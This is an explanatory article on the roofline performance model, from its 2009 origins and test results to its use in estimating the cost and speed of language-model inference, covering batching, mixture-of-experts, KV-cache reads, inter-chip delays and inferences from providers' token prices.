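# The roofline model and its use in analysing the cost and speed of AI inference

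## What the roofline model says

The roofline model gives an upper limit on how fast a program can run on a particular computer. It calculates this limit from how fast the computer does arithmetic, how fast it moves data to and from memory, and how much arithmetic the program does per byte moved. Williams, Waterman and Patterson proposed it in *Roofline* (2009), when chip makers had begun to put several processor cores on one chip and their designs were diverging, which left programmers unsure how to make code fast. They tried it on scientific computing, and engineers and analysts now also apply it to large language models, because a chip that runs one spends much of its time reading the model's very large set of weights from memory. For these models, the roofline gives a first estimate of what an answer costs and how quickly it can arrive.

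### Why processors wait for data

A processor does arithmetic in circuits on the chip, but most of the data sits in separate memory chips, called main memory or DRAM. Each number has to travel to the circuits before they can use it, and the results have to travel back. Caches, which are small, fast memories on the processor, keep copies of data that a program may need again, but they cannot hold all the data for a large problem. If a program does only one multiplication with each number it fetches, the circuits spend most of their time waiting for data, and faster circuits would barely speed up the program. Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the "memory wall". *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that on Nvidia's graphics processors, arithmetic speed for 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold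 from 2012 to 2022, while memory speed rose only 17-fold.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second, and one GFLOP/s is a billion per second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its main memory and its arithmetic units. On most AI chips, the main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory dies beside the processor.

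Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does per byte it moves to or from main memory. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the dot product, which multiplies two lists of N numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. If each number occupies two bytes, the program reads 4N bytes and does N multiplications and N − 1 additions, so its intensity is about one half, however long the lists are. Multiplying two square matrices with N rows and N columns has a much higher intensity when N is large, because each number takes part in N multiplications. The program does about 2N³ operations and, if the caches let it read each number only once, moves 6N² bytes. Its intensity is therefore about N/3, or 1,000 for matrices with 3,000 rows.

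In their 2009 paper, Williams and his co-authors chose the term "operational intensity". Earlier writers had used "arithmetic intensity" when counting traffic between the processor and its caches. Williams and his co-authors wanted to count traffic between the caches and main memory instead, and they wanted a term that would also fit programs that do no arithmetic. The older term has remained in use, but with the newer meaning.

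### The formula and its graph

The formula follows from two running times. Let a program do W operations and move Q bytes, on a chip with a peak of P FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least W/P seconds and the data movement at least Q/B seconds. If the chip can do both at once, the whole program takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

time ≥ max(W/P, Q/B)

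Speed is W divided by the time, and W/Q is the arithmetic intensity. Dividing gives the roofline:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The roofline plot has arithmetic intensity on the horizontal axis and attainable FLOP/s on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Bandwidth times intensity is a straight line with a slope of one, and peak FLOP/s is a horizontal line. The roof follows the lower of the two lines, so it slopes upward and then turns flat. A program's speed lies on the vertical line at its intensity, at or below the roof.

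Under the slanted part, a program is memory-bound. Doubling its arithmetic intensity or the memory bandwidth doubles the speed it can reach, but adding arithmetic circuits doesn't help. Under the flat part, a program is compute-bound, so adding arithmetic circuits raises the speed it can reach, but raising its intensity or the bandwidth doesn't. The two parts meet at the ridge point, the lowest arithmetic intensity at which the chip can reach its peak speed. It equals peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. A chip with a high ridge point can reach full speed only on programs that do many operations per byte.

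Williams and colleagues apply the formula to a computer with two AMD Opteron X2 processors, which has a peak of 17.6 GFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 15 GB/s. They measured the bandwidth with their own test programs, and it is lower than the nominal rate of the memory chips. Their analysis covers kernels, the small computations in which a scientific program spends most of its time. A kernel of intensity 1 is memory-bound because the bandwidth limits it to 15 × 1 = 15 GFLOP/s, which is below the peak. At intensity 2 the bandwidth would allow 30 GFLOP/s, which is above the peak, so the kernel is compute-bound and limited to 17.6 GFLOP/s. The ridge point is 17.6 / 15, or nearly 1.2, which the paper gives as 1.0.

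AMD's next chip, the Opteron X4, had twice as many cores as the X2, and each core could do twice as much arithmetic per clock cycle. Its clock was also slightly faster, so peak performance rose a little more than fourfold, to about 74 GFLOP/s. AMD made the chip fit the old socket to keep circuit boards simple, so it had the same memory channels and bandwidth. The ridge point therefore moved from 1.0 to 4.4. A kernel of intensity 0.5 can reach 7.5 GFLOP/s on either chip, while a kernel of intensity 2 goes from 17.6 to 30 GFLOP/s, a gain of 1.7 times. Only kernels with intensities above 4.4 get the full speedup.

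Many programs run well below the roof, so the model also includes "ceilings", which are lower limits that hold until the programmer makes a specific improvement. The Opteron has separate circuits for additions and multiplications, so a program that does mostly additions leaves half of them unused and cannot pass 8.8 GFLOP/s on the X2. If it also fails to keep several independent operations going, or to use the instructions that work on two numbers at a time, the ceiling drops to 2.2. The slanted part of the roof has ceilings too. A program that does not request data ahead of need gets 11 GB/s instead of 15, or 4.8 if its data also sits in the other processor's memory. The gap between one ceiling and the next is the most a program can gain from the corresponding improvement, which gives the programmer some idea of what to try and in what order.

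### The 2009 test

Williams and colleagues tested the model on four machines with very different designs, using four kernels from scientific computing. The first kernel multiplies a sparse matrix, in which most entries are zero, by a vector. The second simulates an electrically conducting fluid. The third, the stencil kernel, updates each point of a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours, and the fourth computes a three-dimensional Fourier transform. They tuned each kernel heavily for each machine, mostly with software that tries many versions of the code and keeps the fastest. The table gives the resulting speeds in GFLOP/s.

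| Machine | Peak GFLOP/s | Ridge point | Sparse matrix | Fluid | Stencil | Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon | 75 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| AMD Opteron X4 | 74 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Sun UltraSPARC T2+ | 19 | 0.33 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| IBM Cell | 29 | 0.65 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 15.7 |

The Xeon had the highest peak performance but was the slowest on three of the four kernels, while the Cell, with well under half the Xeon's peak, was the fastest on all four. Low arithmetic intensity explains most of this. Intensities across the 16 cases ranged from 0.25 to 1.64, with a median of 0.60, well below the ridge points of 4.4 for the Opteron and 6.7 for the Xeon. At an intensity of 0.60, even perfect code can reach at most about 14% of the Opteron's peak arithmetic rate and 9% of the Xeon's.

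The paper reports that all 16 results fell between the nearest ceiling above and the nearest one below. None exceeded its upper limit, but the Fourier transform on the Sun machine came in slightly below its lower ceiling, at 9.2 GFLOP/s against 9.3. The bracketing is limited evidence for the model, because the paper uses the two ceilings closest to each measured speed, and no program can beat a correctly measured roof. How close the kernels came to the roof is more informative. The sparse-matrix kernel reached 11.1 of a possible 11.2 GB/s on the Xeon and 47.1 of 47.6 on the Cell, so the roofline there was very nearly the actual speed. The Fourier transform on the Sun machine reached less than half of the peak that the roof allowed.

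The authors conclude from these results that the ridge point predicted performance better than clock rate or peak speed did. That conclusion rests on only four machines, and the Sun machine, which had the lowest ridge point, was slower than the Cell on every kernel. The ridge point affects how much of its peak speed a machine can reach, and perhaps how hard the machine is to program. The authors found the Sun machine the easiest to program and the Xeon, which had the highest ridge point, difficult.

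### An upper bound, and the objections to it

The roofline model is a form of bound-and-bottleneck analysis, which identifies the resource that limits a system rather than predicting its exact running time. Williams and Patterson (2008) warned in *The Roofline Model*, a set of slides for a research retreat, that it was not for people who want to tune a program by another 5%. They also stated that the formula assumes computation and communication overlap completely, which means the chip must fetch the next data while it is still working on the current data.

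Real programs overlap computation and data movement only in part. *Kerncraft* (2017), a paper about a tool that predicts the speed of program loops, calls perfect overlap "too optimistic in the general case". With no overlap, the time spent computing and the time spent moving data add up. On the Opteron X2, a job of 17.6 billion operations on 15 GB of data takes one second with full overlap and two seconds without. Doubling is the worst case, because the sum of two times is at most twice the larger one, as *How To Scale Your Model* points out. So missing overlap cannot fully explain why a program runs at a fifth of its roofline speed. The error is smaller away from the ridge point. A job that moves the same 15 GB but does a tenth of the arithmetic takes 1.1 seconds without overlap.

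The 2009 paper answers recurring complaints about the model in a list of "fallacies". One complaint is that the model ignores caches. The paper replies that arithmetic intensity counts only the bytes that pass between the caches and main memory, so the figure already includes whatever the caches save. This seems right, but it means that intensity depends on the machine as well as the program. The smaller of the paper's two Fourier transforms has an intensity of 1.09 in general, but 1.64 on the Xeon and the Opteron, whose caches can hold a whole plane of the data. A bigger cache does not always help, because three of the four kernels already moved close to the minimum number of bytes.

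Another complaint concerns memory latency, the delay between a request for data and its arrival. The original roofline paper answers that the lower bandwidth ceilings represent the effect of this delay. A program gets fewer bytes per second if it doesn't request data early enough to do other work while waiting. This answer works well for programs whose data needs can be predicted, but less well when each step has to wait for the result of the one before, since the basic formula has no term for a fixed delay.

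### Where the model came from

The ratio behind the ridge point is older than the roofline model. Compiler researchers were already comparing a machine's arithmetic rate with its memory rate in the 1980s, under the name "machine balance", which is still used. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) applies the term to an ordinary desktop or server processor, which does about a trillion FLOP/s and moves about 50 GB/s, giving a balance of roughly 20 FLOP per byte. AI chips have much higher ridge points. *How To Scale Your Model* gives about 240 FLOP per byte for Google's TPU v5e and just under 300 for Nvidia's H100, both for 16-bit numbers.

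The roofline model grew out of an attempt to predict the performance of a chip that was still being designed. In 2005 Samuel Williams, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to know how scientific programs would run on the Cell, which Sony, Toshiba and IBM were developing for the PlayStation 3. *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts* (Kincade, 2017) recounts that neither the hardware nor a simulator was available, so Williams had to calculate. Cell programs explicitly move data in blocks and can work on one block while the next is arriving, which makes their timing unusually easy to predict. *The Potential of the Cell Processor for Scientific Computing* (Williams, Shalf and colleagues, 2006) took the longer of computing time and transfer time for each step, then added these times together. It also added a fixed start-up delay of 1,000 clock cycles to every transfer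 to account for latency, which the later roofline formula left out. Williams then looked for a way to draw the bottlenecks, and David Patterson, his thesis adviser, named the resulting graph.

### Terms for language models

A language model consists mainly of parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a prompt, the chip first runs prefill, which processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and so does a lot of arithmetic with each parameter it reads. It then runs decode, which generates the answer one token at a time and has to read parameters from memory again for each token. Decode also rereads the KV cache, which stores the "keys" and "values" of earlier tokens. These are lists of numbers that the model computes once per token and uses to relate new text to old. Despite its name,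 the KV cache normally sits in main memory, not in the small caches on the chip. An operator can serve many users together in a batch, whose size is the number of requests for which one pass through the model produces a token. The chip can then use each parameter it reads for several requests, which raises the arithmetic intensity of decode.

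## From the roofline to the price of a token

To produce one token for every request in a batch, a chip reads each parameter from memory once and does two operations with it per request, a multiplication and an addition. The roofline's two running times then give the length of one decode step. For a model with N parameters of v bytes each and a batch of b requests, on a chip with a peak of P FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second:

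step time = max(vN / B, 2Nb / P)

The step yields b tokens, so the cost of each is the chip's rental for that time divided by b:

cost per token = rental per second × max(vN / (bB), 2N / P)

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, starts from these formulas, which leave out the KV cache for now. The reading term shrinks as the batch grows, because the requests share one pass over the parameters. The arithmetic term stays the same, because every request needs its own arithmetic. The two are equal at the critical batch size:

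b* = vP / (2B)

N cancels out, so the critical batch size does not depend on model size. On the roofline plot, a batch of size b has an arithmetic intensity of 2b/v, and b* is the batch size at which that intensity reaches the ridge point. For 16-bit parameters, which take two bytes each, the intensity is b.

### A worked case

In this example, a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters runs on one H100, which performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, reads memory at 3.3 TB/s and rents for $2 an hour. Reading the 16 GB of parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 16 microseconds, so at a batch size of 1 the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. The critical batch size is about 300.

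| Batch size | Step time | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 206 | $2.69 |
| 10 | 4.8 ms | 206 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 4.8 ms | 206 | $0.027 |
| 303 (b*) | 4.8 ms | 206 | $0.009 |
| 1,000 | 16 ms | 63 | $0.009 |

Adding requests to a batch lowers the cost per token without slowing any of them down until the batch reaches b*. Enlarging the batch further slows every request and saves no more money. Erdil points out that an operator with more than b* requests should therefore start a second copy of the model instead.

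Providers charge much more than 0.9 cents per million tokens for such a model. Erdil reports that in 2024 the hosting company Fireworks charged 20 cents per million for Llama 3 8B, a model of this size, and delivered about 400 tokens per second. That speed accounts for part of the difference. One H100 can't exceed 206 tokens per second with 16-bit parameters, so a faster service has to spread the model over several chips, which then wait for each other, or use another technique, such as storing the parameters in fewer bits. Real chips also fall short of their peaks. Erdil assumes they sustain 70% of their nominal arithmetic rate and 75% of their bandwidth.

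Reading the KV cache adds to the cost. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and if the caches of 303 requests fill the 64 GB that the parameters leave free, each step has to read all 80 GB. The step then takes 24 milliseconds instead of 4.8, and a million tokens cost 4.4 cents. Demand also varies over the day, so batches are often smaller than the operator would like. The price also includes the provider's margin, but once Erdil accounts for the delays between chips, the price appears to be less than twice the cost of renting them.

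### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The arithmetic per token falls to two operations per active parameter. The reading hardly falls at all, because the tokens in a large batch choose different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32 and the choices are independent, a batch of 100 already needs 96% of the experts, by Erdil's formula. Setting the two times equal again gives:

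b* = vP / (2B) × total parameters / active parameters

The critical batch size so grows in proportion to the sparsity factor. Reiner Pope, who co-wrote *How To Scale Your Model*, works through this case in *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture released as an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026. Pope runs MatX, an AI chip design start-up in which Patel has invested.

Pope puts the hardware term at about 300 for most graphics processors and uses a sparsity factor of 8, because DeepSeek's model supposedly activates 32 of its 256 experts. Multiplying the two gives a b* of 2,400, and Pope and Patel settle on 2,000 to 3,000. The figure of 32 active experts seems to be a slip. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives 8 active experts out of 256, plus one that every token uses, and later in the lecture Pope speaks of "maybe 1 in 32". The sparsity factor should also be calculated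 from parameters rather than experts, since the attention parameters are used for every token. Pope's own parameter counts for the same model, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion, give a sparsity factor of 19 and a critical batch size of about 5,700.

The correction affects how much traffic an operator needs to be efficient. Pope expects a step to take 15 to 20 milliseconds, roughly the time a chip needs to read its entire HBM once, because a longer step would only leave time to read the same data again. The H100's 24 milliseconds is close to this range. At about 64 steps per second, a batch of 2,000 yields 128,000 tokens per second, which Pope compares with the hundreds of millions per second that Google has announced for its Gemini models. A batch of 5,700 yields about 365,000, nearly three times as many but still well under 1% of Gemini's traffic. Patel at first thought that batching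 did little to push the industry towards centralization, but after Pope's comparison he remarked that even a thousandth of Gemini's traffic is a lot. Pope adds that operators usually use batches of two to three times b*, because real machines are less efficient than the roofline.

Designers accept the larger batch because sparsity saves arithmetic. Pope cites an older experiment in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters did as well as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. The extra experts take up a lot of memory, but with enough users, reading them adds little to the cost of each token.

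### Long contexts

The KV cache behaves differently from the parameters, because each request has its own. If a context of L tokens takes up k bytes per token, the memory time of a step becomes (vN + bLk) / B. Dividing by the batch gives:

memory time per token = vN / (bB) + Lk / B

The batch size appears only in the parameter term. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compressing the KV cache, describes the same shift. The parameters are the main burden when contexts are short and batches are small, and the KV cache is the main burden when contexts are long and batches are large.

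How bad this is depends on how much arithmetic the chip does with each cached number. In every layer, the model relates the new token to the earlier ones in many parallel "heads". Each head computes a query, a list of d numbers, and multiplies it with the stored key of each earlier token to find out how relevant that token is. It then adds up the stored values, weighted by relevance. Each of these operations takes 2d FLOP per earlier token, so a head does 4d in total. In many models, including the Llama and Mistral families, a group of g query heads shares one set of keys and values. For each earlier token the chip then reads one key and one value, which together take 2dv bytes, and does 4gd FLOP with them:

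arithmetic intensity = 4gd / (2dv) = 2g / v

With 16-bit numbers, the intensity equals the group size g. An H100 has a ridge point of about 300, so a model without sharing (g = 1) can use only about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic rate while it reads the cache. Erdil gives group sizes of 4 to 12 for leading open models with conventional attention, so these models are memory-bound at long contexts whatever the batch size.

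For example, Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and a group size of 12, has a cache of about 360 KB per token, or 36 GB for a context of 100,000 tokens. The chips have to read all of it for every token they generate, so a million output tokens require reading 36 million GB. At 3.3 TB/s, this takes one H100 10,900 seconds, or about three hours, and costs $6.06 at $2 an hour. The arithmetic with the parameters would cost 14 cents at peak rates. Changing the batch size does not reduce the $6.06, and the caches take up more memory than the parameters once the batch exceeds 7. An operator can mix long requests with short ones to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, but Erdil expects only limited gains from this. Speculative decoding helps more directly, because it checks several tokens each time the chips read the cache.

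DeepSeek-V3 avoids the limit by using multi-head latent attention. For each earlier token and layer it stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, and all 128 heads use it as both key and value. The chip does 4 × 512 FLOP per head for every 512 numbers it reads, so with two-byte numbers the intensity is 4 × 128 / 2 = 256 FLOP per byte, close to the H100's ridge point. Each head has to do more arithmetic, because it works on lists of 512 numbers instead of 128. Erdil finds that attention arithmetic often becomes the bottleneck for such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. But the cache is only about 60 KB per token, and reading it at a context of 100,000 tokens costs about $1 per million tokens instead of $6.06.

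Pope leaves attention arithmetic out of the lecture's formulas and says that it becomes noticeable only "up in the millions of tokens", which can't be true of all models. At a context of 100,000 tokens, Mistral Large 2 reads 36 GB of KV cache for each token it generates, at an intensity of 12 FLOP per byte. It therefore does about 430 billion FLOP of attention arithmetic per token, compared with 246 billion FLOP of arithmetic with its parameters. The two amounts are equal at a context of about 57,000 tokens. Pope may be right about models in which only a few layers attend to the whole context, or which attend to a selection of earlier tokens.

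### Inferring costs from public prices

In the last part of the lecture, Pope and Patel use the formulas in reverse to estimate what happens inside AI companies' data centres from the prices they charge. The method assumes that prices follow costs, and Pope argues that competition pushes companies to price this way.

One of their inferences is based on output tokens costing more than input tokens. Prefill is normally compute-bound, while decode may be memory-bound. If output costs five times as much as input, the memory time of decode would be five times its arithmetic time, and Dwarkesh concludes that decode is "tremendously memory bandwidth bottlenecked". Erdil reached a similar result by working from hardware utilisation to price. In the paper's fuller model, decode uses about 17% of the available arithmetic rate for Llama 3 70B. Erdil guessed 50% or more for prefill, which would make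 input about three times cheaper than output. OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024 had about that ratio.

Current prices are higher for output than for input, as the roofline model predicts, but the exact ratio looks like a convention. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, output costs exactly five times as much as input on every current model, from Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 per million tokens to Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's August rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), has the same ratio for all 13 models it covers. The three GPT-6 models on OpenAI's September price list also have it, although the largest costs a hundred times as much as the smallest. Models this different are unlikely to share one ratio of memory time to arithmetic time. Anthropic also keeps the ratio in its fast mode, where it doubles both prices, even though a smaller decode batch would make only the output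 more expensive.

The price of long prompts can also be used to estimate the size of the cache. Patel notes that Gemini 3.1 costs 50% more above 200,000 tokens, and Pope suggests that this is roughly where reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. Pope guesses that the model has 100 billion active parameters. At 8-bit precision an H100 does 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the arithmetic for one token would take 0.1 milliseconds, during which the chip can read about 330 MB. Dividing that by 200,000 tokens of context gives a cache of about 1,650 bytes per token. Pope, who uses a rounded hardware ratio of 300, gets 1,667.

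Pope calls the figure plausible, "if maybe a little bit small", and shows that a model could reach it by sharing one cache among all its layers. Open models store much more per token, about 36 times as much in the case of DeepSeek-V3. With DeepSeek-V3's numbers, the same formula gives a crossover at about 2,000 tokens, not 200,000. Google may well have a much more compact cache, but the estimate depends directly on the guess of 100 billion parameters and on the assumption that Google put its price step at the crossover.

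Cache reads also don't explain how the surcharge is split between input and output. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens, from $2 to $4, but raises the output price by only half, from $12 to $18, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro API Pricing Calculator*. OpenAI also doubles the input price and adds half to the output price for all three GPT-6 models, above a threshold that the web agency Creole Studios gives as 272,000 tokens. If cache reads caused the surcharge, it should fall almost entirely on output, because prefill reads the cache once for many tokens. A doubled input price fits better with attention arithmetic, which grows with the length of the prompt and which Pope left out. Scarce memory could also be a reason, because a long request occupies space that several short ones could use.

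Anthropic's 2025 price list had a separate long-context price for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. On most of its models, Anthropic now charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 9,000-token one. Long prompts presumably still cost more per token to serve, so either the difference has become small or users with short prompts are paying part of it. The exception is Haiku 5.5, whose prices rise fivefold above 100,000 tokens. This fits the roofline, since in a small model reading the cache starts to take longer than the parameter arithmetic at a shorter context length, unless the cache is smaller too.

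Patel opened the lecture by asking about "fast mode", which offered 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. Pope's main explanation is a smaller batch, which can shorten the step by reducing KV cache reads. Without those reads, step time would not change with batch size below b*. Cost per token is proportional to step time divided by batch size, so if the step is 2.5 times shorter and each token costs six times as much, the batch must be 15 times smaller. If the step is memory-bound and the number of chips stays the same, cache reads must have taken up 64% of the normal step and parameter reads 36%, which is a reasonable split.

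Anthropic later cut the price of fast mode. When it launched fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged $30 and $150 per million tokens against a normal $5 and $25, with a 50% discount for the first ten days (Willison, *7th February 2026*, 2026). About a month after the lecture, it released Opus 4.8 with the same normal price and speed-up, but with fast mode at a third of the old price (Axios, *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8*, 2026), which is twice the normal price instead of six times. The formulas also fit the new price if the batch is five times smaller and cache reads take 75% of the normal step. Since they fit both prices, neither price is much evidence for them. Anthropic describes fast mode only as the same model in a configuration that favours speed over cost, which could also mean more chips per copy of the model or speculative decoding, which Pope mentions.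 The high initial price may simply have kept demand down while capacity was short. OpenAI's fast mode now also costs about double for about 2.5 times the speed, according to MindStudio.

Patel also asked about the opposite, a "slow mode" for customers willing to wait. Pope expects little from it, because a larger batch cannot reduce the arithmetic or the cache reads that each request needs. Anthropic and OpenAI sell delayed processing at half price. The discount is modest, as Pope's argument would suggest, but it may come more from using otherwise idle chips at quiet hours than from larger batches.

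Pope's most speculative inference is about which kinds of memory hold stored prompts. A company can keep the KV cache of a prompt and reload it when the same text is sent again, instead of recomputing it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. Pope reasons that the best place to keep data for a given period is a memory that takes about that long to read in full. Pope roughly estimates that this takes a minute for flash storage and an hour for spinning disks, so Anthropic may be using these two, though Pope was "kind of shocked" at the idea of disks. A company might also choose five minutes and an hour simply because they are round numbers. Reloading used to cost a tenth of the input price and now costs a fortieth on Fable 5.2, while the storage periods and their surcharges have stayed the same.

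## Where networks and real machines depart from the model

In 2024 the fastest provider on Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters, at only about 150 tokens per second. The single-chip formula implies that providers could go much faster by using more chips. Eight chips have eight times the memory bandwidth of one, so a model split over them should finish each step in an eighth of the time at the same cost per token. Jacob Steinhardt calculated in 2022 that using eight times as many chips, by halving all three dimensions of each matrix multiplication, only doubles the data that the chips read and exchange. By this calculation, an operator could quadruple the speed for every doubling of cost. To explain why providers don't go much further, Erdil set out to build a roofline for a whole inference system, since programmers had one only for single kernels.

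### The delay between chips

When several chips share a layer, each computes only part of a result. An all-reduce combines the parts over the network before the next multiplication can start. A standard layer has four multiplications in a row, two for attention and two in the feed-forward block, so it needs four all-reduces.

Erdil's simple model assumes that a message takes 1 µs to pass from one chip to the next. In a ring of R chips, the partial sums travel round once to add up and once more to reach every chip, which takes 2(R − 1) hops. Operators do best to cut large matrices along both dimensions, so only about √N of the N chips take part in any one all-reduce. At the critical batch size, the arithmetic adds no time to the reading, which leaves two terms:

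step time = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + (reading time on one chip) / N

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 GB of 16-bit parameters. One H100 would need 42 ms to read those parameters if its memory could hold them all.

| Chips | Waiting (ms) | Reading (ms) | Step (ms) | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 234 |
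| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 102 |

Beyond 26 chips, each additional chip adds more waiting time than it saves in reading time, so even an operator who doesn't care about cost has no speed to gain by adding more. Setting the derivative of the step time to zero gives this optimum as N = (42.4 ms / 0.32 ms)^(2/3), where 0.32 ms is 80 × 4 × 1 µs.

At this optimum, reading takes only 1.6 of the 4.3 ms, so doubling the memory bandwidth saves 0.8 ms, or 19% of the step. The operator can then also drop to about 16 chips, which reduces the waiting and brings the saving to 24%. Erdil's rule of thumb for doubling bandwidth is a saving of 20% or less. Halving the delay per hop would save 35%. Groq, whose chips keep the model in fast on-chip memory, offers some evidence that speed rises much less than bandwidth. Its chips have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but it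 served models only two to three times as fast as the best provider on Nvidia hardware. The simple model predicts a speedup of roughly the cube root of 24, or 2.9 times.

For large models, the shortest step time grows with the number of layers to the power of 2/3 and the number of parameters to the power of 1/3. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameters, as it roughly did in one well-known series of models, step time grows with the square root of the parameters. A dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, would then run at half the speed if it were four times as large. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had best step times of 4, 13 and 32 ms, and scaling up from the smallest with this rule gives 11 and 33 ms for the other two. The rule is less reliable than this fit suggests. Erdil's own maximum speeds for Llama 3 8B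 and 70B are 966 and 234 tokens per second, a ratio of 4.1 instead of the predicted 3.0, because the larger model has 2.5 times as many layers instead of the 1.7 times that the rule assumes. Erdil also warns that several effects missing from the simple model seem to cancel out.

### What the full model adds

Under the simple model, the fastest configuration costs only three times as much per token as the cheapest, which is far from what providers experience. The model ignores the time the network takes to transfer data, as distinct from its latency. Transfer time grows with the batch, because every request has its own intermediate results. With 100 requests per chip and 10,000 numbers per request, it adds about 16 µs to each all-reduce within a server of eight H100s. A larger batch shares the time spent reading parameters among more requests, but it doesn't reduce the transfer time per request,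 so a fast service does best with a batch below the critical size.

Erdil's full model also includes attention and uses delays from the code of Nvidia's communication library. Starting an all-reduce takes 6.8 µs, and starting a multiplication on the chip takes another 4 µs. Llama 3 70B does both 320 times per token, for a total delay of 3.5 ms. Ordinary decoding therefore could not exceed 289 tokens per second on any number of chips. With mixture-of-experts models, an operator can reduce communication by putting different experts on different chips. Each token's data then goes only to the chips that hold its experts, which requires much less communication than cutting every matrix into pieces.

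### Speculative decoding and quantization

Even with 8-bit parameters, the full model could not reproduce the speed and price that the leading provider offered for Llama 3 70B. Erdil concludes that the provider was using speculative decoding or something similar. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens, and the large model computes its own probability for each in a single pass. The system accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone. If each token has an 80% chance of acceptance, four proposals yield about three tokens per pass.

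The next table gives Erdil's results at that acceptance rate, with Llama 3 8B as the small model and H100s at $2 an hour. For each case, Erdil picked the setup with the highest ratio of speed cubed to price, a weighting that roughly matched what providers offered in 2024.

| Model (16-bit) | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 69 | $0.52 | 8 |
| with speculative decoding | 95 | $0.51 | 6 |
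| Llama 3.1 405B | 35 | $6.54 | 31 |
| with speculative decoding | 71 | $7.33 | 23 |

The larger model doubles its speed for 12% more money. The smaller one becomes 38% faster at the same cost, although Erdil's text gives a gain of 66%, perhaps for a different point on the cost curve.

Quantization, which stores the parameters in fewer bits, lowers cost more than it raises speed. When Erdil reduces Llama 3 70B from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, the speed rises from 83 to 99 and then 122 tokens per second, while the cost falls from $0.70 to $0.37 and then $0.23. (The 16-bit figures differ from those in the table because Erdil gave speed more weight in this comparison.) Each halving of precision raises the speed by about a fifth. The simple model predicts 26%, because halving the bytes cuts reading time as much as doubling the bandwidth does.

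Speculative decoding helps less reliably with newer models. In a dense model that is memory-bound, checking an extra token adds almost no time, because the chips have to read the parameters anyway. Finn, in *The economics of speculative decoding*, analyses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which sends each token to 6 of 256 experts. In a small batch, most proposed tokens need experts that the chips would not otherwise have read, and this extra reading fades only once the batch is well past about 43 tokens. Compressed attention also leaves less spare arithmetic capacity. At a context of 16,000 tokens, Finn calculates that the original form of DeepSeek's compressed attention has an arithmetic intensity of 240 when the model handles one token per pass, just below the ridge point of 281 for Nvidia's B200. With two tokens the intensity is 476, so the attention step is already compute-bound and the second token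 adds nearly its full computation time. Speculative decoding still helps when parameters make up most of the data read and the batch is large enough to use most of the experts.

### Rack-scale machines

Erdil's comparison data come from 2024, when a typical server joined eight H100s and larger groups had to use a slower network. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 now connects 72 chips in one rack through a single fast network, so operators can spread a model's experts across many chips in the same rack. *FastAFD* (2026) does this in decode tests on 4 to 64 chips.

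Results from the rack also weaken the assumption that delay grows with √N. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, replaced the ring with a scheme in which each chip sends its data to all the others at once. They measured memory and network delays on a GB200 rack and calculated a hardware minimum of 1.4 µs per all-reduce, regardless of the number of chips. Their fastest code for small messages came within 7% of this minimum on two chips and took 2.4 µs on 64 chips, about 70% above it. Erdil's simple formula gives 14 µs for 64 chips.

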